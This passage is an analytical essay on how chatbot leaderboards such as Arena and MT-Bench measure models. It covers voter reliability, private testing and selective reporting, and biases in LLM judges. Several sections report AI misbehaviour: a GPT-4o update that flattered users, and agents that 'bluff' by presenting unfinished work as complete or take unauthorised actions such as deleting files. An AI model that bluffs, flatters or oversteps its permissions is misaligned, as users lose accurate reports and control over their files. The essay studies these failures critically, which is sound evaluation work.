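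Surge AI also reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It calls these votes "wrong", which is an overstatement, because two people can prefer different poems without either being wrong. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the sample included ties. If all 500 votes were decisive, 48% agreement would be close to chance, which is hard to reconcile with the 74% that Jung and colleagues found for mathematics. If the sample included ties, 48% could be well above chance, since picking at random among Arena's four buttons would produce agreement only 25% of the time.

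Since September 2025, Arena has removed the votes of people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, so the claim that it has no quality control is out of date. The filter is meant to catch people who vote arbitrarily. A sincere visitor who believes the wrong answer about cake pans may vote much like everyone else, and the filter would then keep the vote. Surge AI's two examples, one about cake pans and one about a line from *The Wizard of Oz*, show that such votes exist, and the mathematics study shows that they are common.

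LMSYS gave a good short defence of counting such preferences when it introduced style control, writing that for a person reading an answer, "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". This is surely right for much of what people ask. A wedding toast has no correct version, and the person giving it is the best judge of whether it will do. Even a correct answer fails if its reader can't follow it. Someone choosing a model for a chat product also has good reason to care which one people enjoy using.

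The weakness of this defence is that visitors vote when they finish reading, and they may feel differently after acting on the answer. The person who asked about the pans was presumably satisfied with the answer until they started baking.

OpenAI ran into this problem on 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that this had probably weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, users in a trial had seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. Training on users'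 approval made the model worse, even though the approval was sincere. Like an Arena vote, a thumbs-up records how someone feels on reading a reply, although there is no rival answer beside it.

In July 2026 Arena introduced a partial remedy, a ranking called Factuality. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), it combines human preference with the correctness of the claims in each answer. A claim counts as correct if credible sources on the internet support it. The setting is off by default, so the main ranking is still based on preference.

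The results support part of Surge AI's case. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factuality scores, and called the two "largely orthogonal", so a high Arena score is weak evidence that a model gets its facts right. Jung and colleagues found a much closer link in mathematics, with a correlation of 0.71 between correctness and preference. A wrong result ruins the answer to a mathematics problem, whereas a false date in a long reply about history is easy to miss. A factuality score is not enough on its own either, because a model that refuses to give any information makes no false claims.

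Collecting more votes would not solve this problem, and neither would predicting them automatically. On 30 July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the company introduced AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models based on millions of Arena preferences. A reward model scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. This is much quicker than waiting for votes, but the scores still reflect whatever mixture of reasons lay behind the original votes.

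### Who votes and what they ask

Arena's voters are self-selected. By January 2024, LMSYS had collected votes from 90,051 people, who cast fewer than three each on average. In that data, 77% of the conversations were in English, 5% were in Chinese, and the rest were spread over more than 100 languages. The conversations averaged 1.3 turns. In mid-2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 700 million conversations, but only about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. The users who vote may well differ from those who don't.

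Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts in the 2025 data into 400 small groups, then into 53 broader topics. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. Some visitors were testing the models, and 205 prompts asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". To limit the influence of frequently repeated prompts, Arena began in July 2025 to keep only some of the votes on the most common ones, which removed about 10% of all votes.

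Although many of the questions are about programming, the overall ranking suits some software teams better than others. Jung and colleagues found that the ranking for questions about servers and storage followed the overall ranking closely, with a correlation above 0.93. The correlation was 0.70 for the visible part of websites and only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 battles and lost 30.

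Arena has published a separate ranking for medicine and healthcare since November 2025, along with seven for other occupations. It assigns votes to these rankings by the subject of the prompt, so a question about a rash counts as medicine whether a dermatologist or a patient asks it. Patients can judge whether an explanation is clear and kind, but many can't judge whether the dose is right, which a hospital also needs to know.

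Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people make their own rankings from the existing votes. The user picks topics from a tree, checks whether sample prompts resemble the work in question, and gives each topic a weight. The tool then recalculates the ranking and shows how each model does on each topic. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a company making a tutoring app removes software questions and advanced topics and gives more weight to explanations suited to its audience. It finds one model that is strong in mathematics and physics and another that is more consistent across subjects, especially in languages. The researchers also tried the tool with ten people who work with AI or study it, and concluded that it made the rankings more transparent and easier to fit to a particular purpose.

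Dividing votes by topic makes each model's win rate less precise. If 135,634 votes were spread evenly over 53 topics and 53 models, each model would have about 97 battles per topic, and about 70 of those would produce a winner. A win rate based on 70 votes has a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 percentage points. Arena now has far more votes, but dividing them among hundreds of models and narrow topics would cause the same problem.

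A user-defined ranking also reweights the questions but keeps the same voters, which matters most where their values affect the result. Jung and colleagues found 81 decisive votes on political or historical disputes in which one answer took a side and the other presented several views. The answer that took a side won 54% of the time, too close to an even split for so small a sample to show a real preference. Different voters could easily produce a different result, and no choice of topics would correct for that. A hospital would do better to shortlist models with a tailored ranking, then have its own staff test them on its own cases.

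### Work that visitors cannot check

Votes are a poor measure of safety because serious harm can be rare, and a vote against a dangerous answer counts the same as any other vote. If a model gave a dangerous answer in one of every thousand battles and lost all of those votes, but otherwise matched its opponents, its win rate would fall from 50% to 49.95%. That would lower its Arena score by about a third of a point.

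Votes can also favor harmful answers, because only the person who made the request votes. Someone who asks for help with a scam will probably prefer the model that provides it, even though the scam would hurt other people. OpenAI's moderation software flagged about 3% of requests on the early Chatbot Arena as unsafe.

Long tasks make even honest votes less informative. Arena (2026) reports that agents on its site wrote 40.3 million lines of code in one week of 2026, roughly 1,000 per coding session. Few people will read that much code before judging it. They can try the finished program and read the agent's summary, but a hidden fault may take weeks to appear.

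Sun and colleagues found signs of this in their data-science reports. Reports with more figures and tables, and reports that took longer to produce, were more likely to win even after the researchers controlled for which model had written them. The researchers also gave 500 pairs of reports to three LLM judges. People chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the judges did on average, and the report with more pages 11.3% more often. The judges favored reports whose agents had used more tools and created more files, and in their explanations they put more emphasis on validation, consistent numbers and statistical support. This suggests that people judge a long piece of work mostly by the parts they can see. It doesn't prove that the judges were right, since using more tools can be wasted effort and LLM judges also have biases about length.

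Arena therefore ranks agents without pairwise votes. When it launched this ranking in June 2026, it assigned a random model to each session and recorded five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaint
- whether the agent carried out corrections to the user's satisfaction
- how quickly the agent recovered after a failed command
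- whether the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist

For each signal, Arena compares a model's average result with the average across all models. If users approved 70% of one model's tasks and 60% of tasks on average, that model would score +10 points on the first signal. The random assignment keeps a model from doing well just because it attracts easier tasks. Arena then averages the signals into a score called net improvement, giving recent sessions more weight. On 13 August, Arena (2026) had data from 1,793,983 sessions with 49 models. Claude Opus 5 led with +12.19% at $1.78 per task, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with +10.86% at $1.38.

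Two of the five signals come from the agent's own actions, which is an improvement on asking only for opinions. But the early definitions were flawed. The signal for corrections covered only what happened after a user complained, so an agent that made ten mistakes and fixed nine could beat one that made a single mistake and failed to fix it. An agent that got everything right earned no credit. On 30 September 2026, Arena began assessing every turn that it can judge. The signal for failed commands had the same flaw because it excluded sessions in which nothing went wrong. Since 12 October, it has measured failures per command.

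The signals based on users' reactions can still reward deception. Arena noticed that agents sometimes leave part of a job unfinished but present it as complete, which it calls "Bluffing". A user who believes the agent will mark the task as a success, so a convincing bluff improves the score. Catching a bluff requires comparing the agent's claims with the work it did.

On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which ranks agents on three kinds of failure in real sessions: unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, the last of which seems very close to bluffing. The index covers conduct that user approval alone would miss. For example, an agent that deletes files without permission might still please a user who never notices. Arena lists the index separately from the main agent ranking, which makes sense because high capability could offset deception in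 a single average. On 18 November Arena revised the agent signals again and introduced a new overall index, so agent scores from before and after that date may not measure quite the same thing.

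## Private testing, data access and selective reporting

A ranking can mislead readers even if every vote is sincere and well informed. A company might test twenty versions of a model on Arena and release only the one that did best, so the public would see its score without learning about the other nineteen.

In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that a few large companies could do this and that Arena's policies also favoured them in other ways. The paper used data on about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 companies and labs. Eight of its thirteen authors worked for Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on Arena. The study began after one of those models, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals. The paper discloses all this, and its other authors came from universities and a non-profit institute, but Cohere stood to gain from the changes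 it recommended. The platform, then called LMArena, answered each charge in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

### Twenty-seven unnamed models

More than a year before the dispute, LMSYS (2024) published a policy that let companies test unreleased models on the site. A company entered its model under a code name. Once the score had settled, LMSYS told the company the result privately, shared a sample of up to 20% of the votes, and took the model off the site. The public ranking listed only models that outsiders could use.

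The published data leave out these private battles, so the researchers collected their own. Between January and March 2025 they used a script to run 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and asked the models who had made them. They voted only for ties to avoid affecting the ranking, and Arena already discards battles in which a model reveals its identity. They counted 27 unnamed models from Meta before its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the separate ranking for images. The researchers found none from academic labs.

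These counts are approximate because models are unreliable about their own origins. Several of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and another 14 models gave no usable answer. The three months also included Meta's preparations for a major release, so other companies may have tested just as heavily at other times.

The researchers called this an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena replied that the policy was public and that any provider could enter as many models as the site had room for. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. That number is weak evidence about earlier practice, because Cohere had never tested privately on the site before the researchers entered models for this study.

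LMArena is right that private testing was no secret. But its 2024 policy covers how the site handles an unreleased model, not whether a company may enter dozens and pick one. A small lab could have read the policy without guessing that 27 entries were acceptable. LMArena promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several versions, which suggests that this hadn't been clear before.

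The researchers never saw the private models' scores, so they couldn't show that Meta or anyone else released its highest-scoring version. 404 Media went further in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, reporting that powerful companies frequently manipulated the ranking. The study shows that they had the opportunity to do so and that some of them did a lot of private testing.

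### What picking the best is worth

Suppose a company enters ten copies of one model, each with a true score of 1,500. With about 1,200 decisive votes per copy against well-matched opponents, each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten measured scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high, or about 1,515. That 15-point error is more than half the gap between first and tenth place in Arena's ranking of 22 November 2026.

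New votes remove this advantage, because new visitors don't know which copy was lucky and vote on it as they would on any other. If Arena threw away the test votes and started again, the expected error would vanish at once. If it kept them, the error would shrink more slowly, to about 8 points once there were as many new votes as old ones and 1.5 points once there were nine times as many.

Now suppose that the ten versions' true scores differ, varying around 1,500 with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the standard error is still 10. The version with the best measured score will on average appear about 34 points above 1,500. The true differences contribute 20² = 400 to the variance of the measured scores and luck contributes 10² = 100, so on average four fifths of this lead is real and the rest is luck. With new votes, the lead will on average shrink by about 7 points, to just over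 27.

The table gives the average gain, in Arena points, for different numbers of versions.

| Versions tested | Identical versions: luck | Differing versions: luck | Differing versions: real advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 6.9 | 27.5 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 8.9 | 35.7 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 10.1 | 40.2 |

The researchers tested the first case on the real site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is correct, because with intervals of about ±21 points, two copies of one model will differ by 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is not unusual. But it doesn't answer the complaint, since a company that can keep the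 higher of two scores benefits from this noise.

For identical models, the two sides' estimates are close. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The researchers' formula multiplies the standard error by √(2 ln N), where N is the number of models. It gives 17.7 points for the same case, but it is an upper bound. (For ten models with a standard error of 10, it gives 21 points, while the exact average is 15.) The exact average for 50 models is about 14 points, or about 12 if a quarter of the votes are ties, because ties make the results vary less. The remaining difference of about one point is minor.

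The larger disagreement is about versions that differ from each other. The researchers call the whole gain a bias that never disappears, however many votes come in. This is misleading, because the chosen version really does win more votes than the average one. LMArena replied that "a good benchmark should help people find the best model", and that a company does nothing wrong by using the site to find its best version.

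That is a fair defence of the score, but it is weaker as a defence of the comparison between companies. If one company enters 27 versions and another enters one, the ranking compares the best of 27 with the other company's only version. The researchers simulated this and found that the company with the weaker set of models could finish ahead. The winning version is also the best only for the people who vote on Arena. Developers often finish with several candidates that are about equally good overall but strong at different tasks. If they choose between them by Arena votes, they may pass over one that would have suited a hospital or a bank better.

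The size of the gain in practice remains unclear. The preprint of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two figures from its simulation. According to a summary box, testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, but according to the main text and an appendix, testing 20 adds about 50. These can't both describe the same simulation, because testing more versions never lowers the expected highest score. The first figure would require true scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread themselves, so the result was not evidence about its site. Neither figure appears in the abstract of the version presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, or in the conference slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues.

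The best real-world evidence comes from a single pair of models, two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that were each slightly better on different tests. The researchers entered both, and the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between. The 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so at least part of it is probably real. However, one pair is not enough to estimate how much Meta gained from testing 27 variants.

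When a company's model leads a ranking, readers usually don't know how many versions the company tested. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how many hidden versions there could be before a lead stopped being convincing. That number depends on how much the versions' errors overlap. Similar versions tested on the same fixed questions tend to get lucky on the same ones, so 27 of them give a company fewer chances of a lucky high score than 27 unrelated models would. Under a range of assumptions, Yang and Chen found that 27 similar versions call for the same caution as 5 to 19 independent ones. If a lead of 1.64 standard errors would be convincing for a single entry, the lead must be about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors when the entry was chosen from 27 similar versions.

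On Arena, each version answers different visitors, so the errors probably overlap less and the effective number of versions is closer to the actual number. Yang and Chen also assume that the company fixed its list of versions before it saw any results. A company that builds each new version in response to the last one's score searches much more widely. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that a winner's score may then fail to predict its performance on fresh data. They propose freezing the shortlist once the search is over.

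Hidden testing matters only for leads that would otherwise be convincing, and there may be few of these. Yang and Chen checked 394 leads of one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking based on fixed tests. Only three passed an ordinary significance test, even before correcting for hidden versions.

### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, a model called Maverick ranked second on LMArena. The ranked model was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download was a different model, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

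The experimental version's score was misleading because the public could not get that model. Luck cannot explain a fall of thirty places. If 27 identical models were tested and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be only about 20 points too high. More votes on the experimental version would probably have confirmed that people liked it.

The 2024 policy should already have excluded that version from the ranking, since it allowed only models with published weights, a public API or a public service. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised for human preference, and promised to update its own policies. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, called this response a "pseudo-apology".

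When *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared a few weeks later, LMArena stressed that it published only the score of the model that a company released. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed, because a company could still test dozens of versions and release the one with the highest score. The rule would have prevented the mix-up over Maverick, but Meta could still have tested 27 models and chosen one.

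LMArena then announced a change to address the role of luck in private testing. Until then, it had listed a tested model once the model had 2,000 votes, including those from before its release, so the first public score could include the full effect of luck in choosing which model to release. Under the new plan, if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would mark the score as "provisional" until it had another 2,000 votes from after the model's release.

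The label helps, but the threshold is rather high, since a company that tests exactly ten versions doesn't get one. If LMArena adds 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones, half of the expected error remains when it removes the label. Ranking the released model on new votes alone would be simpler, though the company would have to wait longer for a precise score.

The researchers asked LMArena to publish the scores of all private versions permanently and to cap the number that one company can test at once, perhaps at three. LMArena's plans included neither. There is some reason not to publish every score, since readers can't use unreleased models and a company that fears an embarrassing result may test less. Neither concern justifies hiding the number of versions tested. Willison suggested adding a footnote to any model in first place, giving the number of versions the company had tested and the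 scores of the others. Yang and Chen also want the count, along with a record showing that the company fixed its list of versions before it saw the results. A company could provide both without revealing how its models work.

### Prompts as training data

Private testing also gives a company data. Each battle sends a visitor's prompt to two models, and a company that runs its model on its own servers can keep every prompt it receives. A lab whose model runs on someone else's servers must rely on the public data or ask LMArena for 20% of the battles involving its models. Companies that enter more models also collect more prompts. When the researchers increased their private models from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

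They estimated how much of Arena's data had gone to each kind of provider:

| Recipient | Estimated share of data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All companies' closed models together, including these two | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

Anyone can download the weights of models in the last two groups, but the researchers counted a model as fully open-source only if its licence was permissive.

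LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of the battles and that the researchers' low figure for open-source models left out well-known ones such as Llama and Gemma. The researchers' two open groups add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, so the dispute is mostly about which models to call open. The researchers found a more striking gap between companies and academic labs, with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together receiving 62.8% of the data, 68 times as much as a group of leading academic and non-profit labs.

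Part of the imbalance comes from how often the site shows each model. On their busiest days, one model from Google and one from OpenAI each took part in 34% of the battles that the researchers sampled. The only model from Reka, a small company, never exceeded 3.3%. These figures exaggerate the usual difference because each is a model's highest share on any single day, in samples of 100 to 200 battles. Samples that small are noisy, and taking the highest of many noisy measurements inflates the result, as it also does with Arena scores.

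LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That makes sense for a website that depends on unpaid voters. Active sampling, which the researchers urged LMArena to use, instead favours the pairs of models whose results are most uncertain. Showing the best models more often also means that the companies already in the lead learn the most about what visitors ask.

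To test whether this knowledge is useful, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model. All three received the same amount of training, but with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples taken from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. The researchers compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

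| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which the researchers reported as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena replied that the experiment showed nothing about its own ranking, since Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model in place of human voters. The reply is right about the 112% figure, which readers could easily mistake for a gain on Arena itself. The researchers chose Arena-Hard because its rankings of models had matched Arena's very closely. But the match might be looser for a model trained on data so similar to the test, particularly if the training taught it a style that GPT-4o rates highly.

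The researchers saw the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the Arena data had taught the model to do well on Arena and little else. I don't think the scores can show this, because MMLU scores had also barely moved when training on 3,000 selected conversations more than doubled the MT-Bench score of the base model LLaMA-7B. The Arena examples may have made the Cohere model better at open-ended questions in general. A fairer test would use open-ended prompts from somewhere other than Arena.

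Even so, the data are probably useful. Many prompts recur from month to month, so a developer who knows what visitors ask can prepare for it without training on any battles. Training on the data is not against the rules either, since the 2024 policy offered early access to providers "who wish to improve their models". The researchers' stronger complaint is that some providers get far more data than others.

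### Rigged votes

The advantages described so far all come from honest votes. Several groups, including Min and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, have shown that dishonest voters could also push a chosen model up or down the ranking, in some cases cheaply. *The Leaderboard Illusion* mentions this work but doesn't test whether anyone had rigged votes on the live site, because its researchers had no access to the raw votes.

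Arena keeps the models anonymous and has added checks for automated visitors, limits on votes from one internet address, and methods for detecting malicious users. Its later filter for anomalous voting patterns should also help prevent manipulation. But LMArena told companies when their private tests began and which code names their models had, and the researchers warn that this could make manipulation easier. Overturning a large lead would take a great many false votes, but a few dozen might be enough to change the order of two nearly tied models.

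### Who pays for the ranking

In 2024 LMSYS wrote that gifts of money and computing credits were the platform's only funding and came with "no strings attached". Arena became a company in April 2025 and that September began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's visitors. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026), sales had reached an annual rate of $30 million by December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. In January 2026 investors put in $150 million at a valuation of nearly $2 billion, bringing the total raised to $250 million.

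Arena now earns money from the kind of company it ranks, and those companies cite its rankings when they launch new models. This is a conflict of interest even if nobody at Arena changes a score. Arena decides how many private versions to allow, how often to show each model and what to disclose, and these decisions affect its customers. Customers also pay by usage, so if they use the service to compare unreleased versions, Arena earns more when they test more of them.

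LMArena responded to *The Leaderboard Illusion* by saying that it applied one policy to every provider and stood by its integrity. That response predates the paid service, so it doesn't address the conflict of interest the service created. Arena has a strong commercial reason to be fair, because its analyses would be worth much less if people stopped trusting the ranking. But this mainly discourages favours that outsiders can detect, and outsiders cannot see private tests. If Arena published a list of its paying customers with the number of versions each had tested, readers could look for favouritism themselves.

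Some of Arena's critics have commercial interests too. Cohere competes on the ranking, and Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as firms including Surge, which made one of the harshest attacks on Arena's voters. These interests are a reason to check the critics' numbers, several of which do need correcting. But the basic point about choosing the best of many versions is simple arithmetic, regardless of who makes it.

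Readers have few other rankings to consult. Yupp, the only other start-up that ranked models by public votes, closed in March 2026. Willison relays a suggestion from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to look at OpenRouter, which lets developers switch easily between many companies' models and publishes how much each model is used. These developers have real work to do and pay for the models they use, so they have good reason to choose carefully. But a cheap model may be popular because of its price, and one very large customer could change the ranking by switching models.

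## Grading by a single model

An Arena score combines the preferences of thousands of visitors, while an MT-Bench score comes from one judge, so a mistake that the judge makes regularly can affect every MT-Bench rating.

### From a prompt to a score

For the first turn, the judge receives an instruction, the user's question and one answer. The judge puts its rating in double square brackets, where a program can easily find it. For the second turn, the judge receives the whole conversation and an instruction to focus on the second answer. If the question has a right answer, the prompt also includes a reference answer for each turn.

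The MT-Bench score is the average of 160 ratings, so changing one rating by a point moves the score by only about 0.006. But if the judge rated all 20 writing answers one point too high, the score would rise by 0.125.

In pairwise comparison, the prompt calls the two models Assistant A and Assistant B. This method requires far more judgments than grading each answer on its own, especially if the judge model compares every pair in both orders. The table counts each turn as a separate judgment.

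| Models | Single-answer grading | Every pair, in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 960 | 4,800 |
| 20 | 3,200 | 60,800 |
| 100 | 16,000 | 1,584,000 |

Adding reference answers to either method costs little, because the judge can solve each question once and reuse the solution for every model.

Single-answer grading produces a tie when two answers both get an 8, even if one is slightly better. Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's first-turn ratings into wins and ties and compared them with its pairwise verdicts. The two methods agreed 97% of the time when both picked a winner, but only 70% when ties were included. Because they rarely picked opposite winners, single-answer grading, the cheaper method, is probably good enough for comparing models that differ widely in quality.

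### Errors that more questions cannot remove

Suppose a judge's ratings contain random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the average of 160 ratings has a standard error of about 0.16. With 16,000 ratings, it falls to about 0.016. Now suppose the judge also adds 0.3 points to any answer written in a certain style. The average score of a model that always writes in that style will be 0.3 points higher, whether it is based on 160 ratings or 16,000.

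A confidence interval of this kind accounts for random variation in the choice of questions and in the judge's individual ratings, but not for a bias that all the ratings share. If there is such a bias, adding questions can make the result more misleading, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

Some shared errors are harmless. A judge that is half a point too strict lowers every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. A preference for the first of two answers also cancels out on average if each model comes first half the time. Biases are serious when they consistently favor particular models, as a preference for long answers or for the judge's own writing can.

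### The order of the answers

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice. Three judges then compared each pair of answers in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

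The remaining replies were in the wrong format. The prompt included a warning against position bias, but GPT-4 was almost as consistent (62.5%) with a shorter prompt that left the warning out. Claude-v1 also favoured the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2%, and it favoured the second answer more often than the first.

This test was hard because two answers from one model may be equally good. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it gave the same verdict in both orders 98.8% of the time. Consistency also varied by subject, with GPT-4 consistent on 86% of mathematics and coding pairs but only 36% of humanities pairs. In one example about business etiquette in Japan, it called whichever answer came first more detailed.

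Newer judges vary widely in position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 of them on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Newer and larger models generally did better, but there were exceptions, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper relative of the best performer, at 12.5 points.

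Running a judge several times on the same pair of answers in the same order does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B consistently favoured one position, so it almost always repeated its verdict when it was given the same pair in the same order, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1.

Other recent tests found much larger effects. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to pick the better of two summaries and could not declare a tie. Swapping the order reversed 24% of GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts ranged from 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 76.2% for Llama3-8B. Order probably matters less in MT-Bench's comparisons than it does for two similar summaries, because the six models compared differ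 greatly in quality.

Judges no longer reliably favour the first answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs of summaries on which order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. The judge chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these pairs and whichever came first in only one. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured a bias of just 4.1 points for the same model, so a result from one task is weak evidence about another.

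How much this matters depends on how the verdicts are used. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the pairs with the most inconsistent verdicts often matter least for recovering a ranking. If two answers are nearly equal, it hardly matters which one wins. But a developer choosing between two similar versions of a model has mostly pairs like these, so a judge's position bias could hide a real improvement.

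### Longer answers

To test whether judges favor longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then inserted the new version above the original. An answer about molecular biology, for example, now explained transcription and translation twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%).

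The test covers only a crude kind of padding. GPT-4 could resist a repeated list and still favor an answer with three extra paragraphs of plausible but useless advice.

Norman and colleagues found hardly any preference for length in 21 current judges. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. This is encouraging but strange, because longer answers are sometimes better for explaining more, so even an unbiased judge could show a clear positive correlation. The researchers used a single prompt and caution against assuming that the bias has gone. Repeating the padded-list test on these judges would be more informative, because that test changes length without changing content.

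### A judge's own answers

A judge may also favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that LLM judges and human judges gave each model. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the models were biased towards their own answers.

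More data alone would not have settled the question, because a good model should often prefer its own answers. Later studies therefore looked at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than the competing answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a flaw in this approach. A judge that cannot solve a problem may vote for its own wrong answer simply because it cannot tell which answer is right.

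Their remedy was to replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

self-preference = chance of voting for its own wrong answer − chance of voting for another model's wrong answer

On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B favored its own wrong answers less than those of other models. It gave its own an average chance of 33.5%, which would look like a strong bias without the comparison, and gave other models' about 41%, so its self-preference was −7.6 points. Roytburg and colleagues re-examined earlier results using other models' wrong answers as a control, and about half were no longer statistically significant.

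On open-ended questions from AlpacaEval, the measured bias was close to zero or slightly negative for the three smallest Qwen 2.5 judges, but 4.9 points for the model with 7 billion parameters, 9.2 for the one with 14 billion and 11.9 for the one with 32 billion. The researchers used three other language models to decide which answer was worse, a method from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), so preferences shared by those three models could have affected the result.

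In the raw scores from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 rated its own work 0.86 points higher than other models' work and Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own 0.51 points higher, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

By contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that all its judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, with the largest effects for two GPT models. The size of the effect depended heavily on the measure. A judge's win rate for its own answers ignores how other judges rated them. Even the better measure, which compares ranks across judges, can't fully separate self-preference from factual error. A model may wrongly call a drug safe in its answer and then, as a judge, approve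 that answer because of the same error.

A judge can also favour models from its own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgments from four older families of open models, with no judge grading its own answers. Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others makes any judge from a strong family look biased. By that measure, Qwen had a bias of 16 percentage points and Yi had almost none.

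Awuni and colleagues asked whether answers got more support from a judge in their own model family than from the other three judges. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. Yi's answers got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. The advantage was 7.6 points for both families and ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across all four. Adding human judgments of quality to the analysis did not reduce the effect.

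One likely cause of this bias is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and these probabilities were on average about twice as high for answers from the judge's own family. Accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, though that does not prove that familiarity causes the bias. If it does, hiding the models' names would not prevent the bias, because the judge responds to the writing itself.

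### Problems the judge cannot solve

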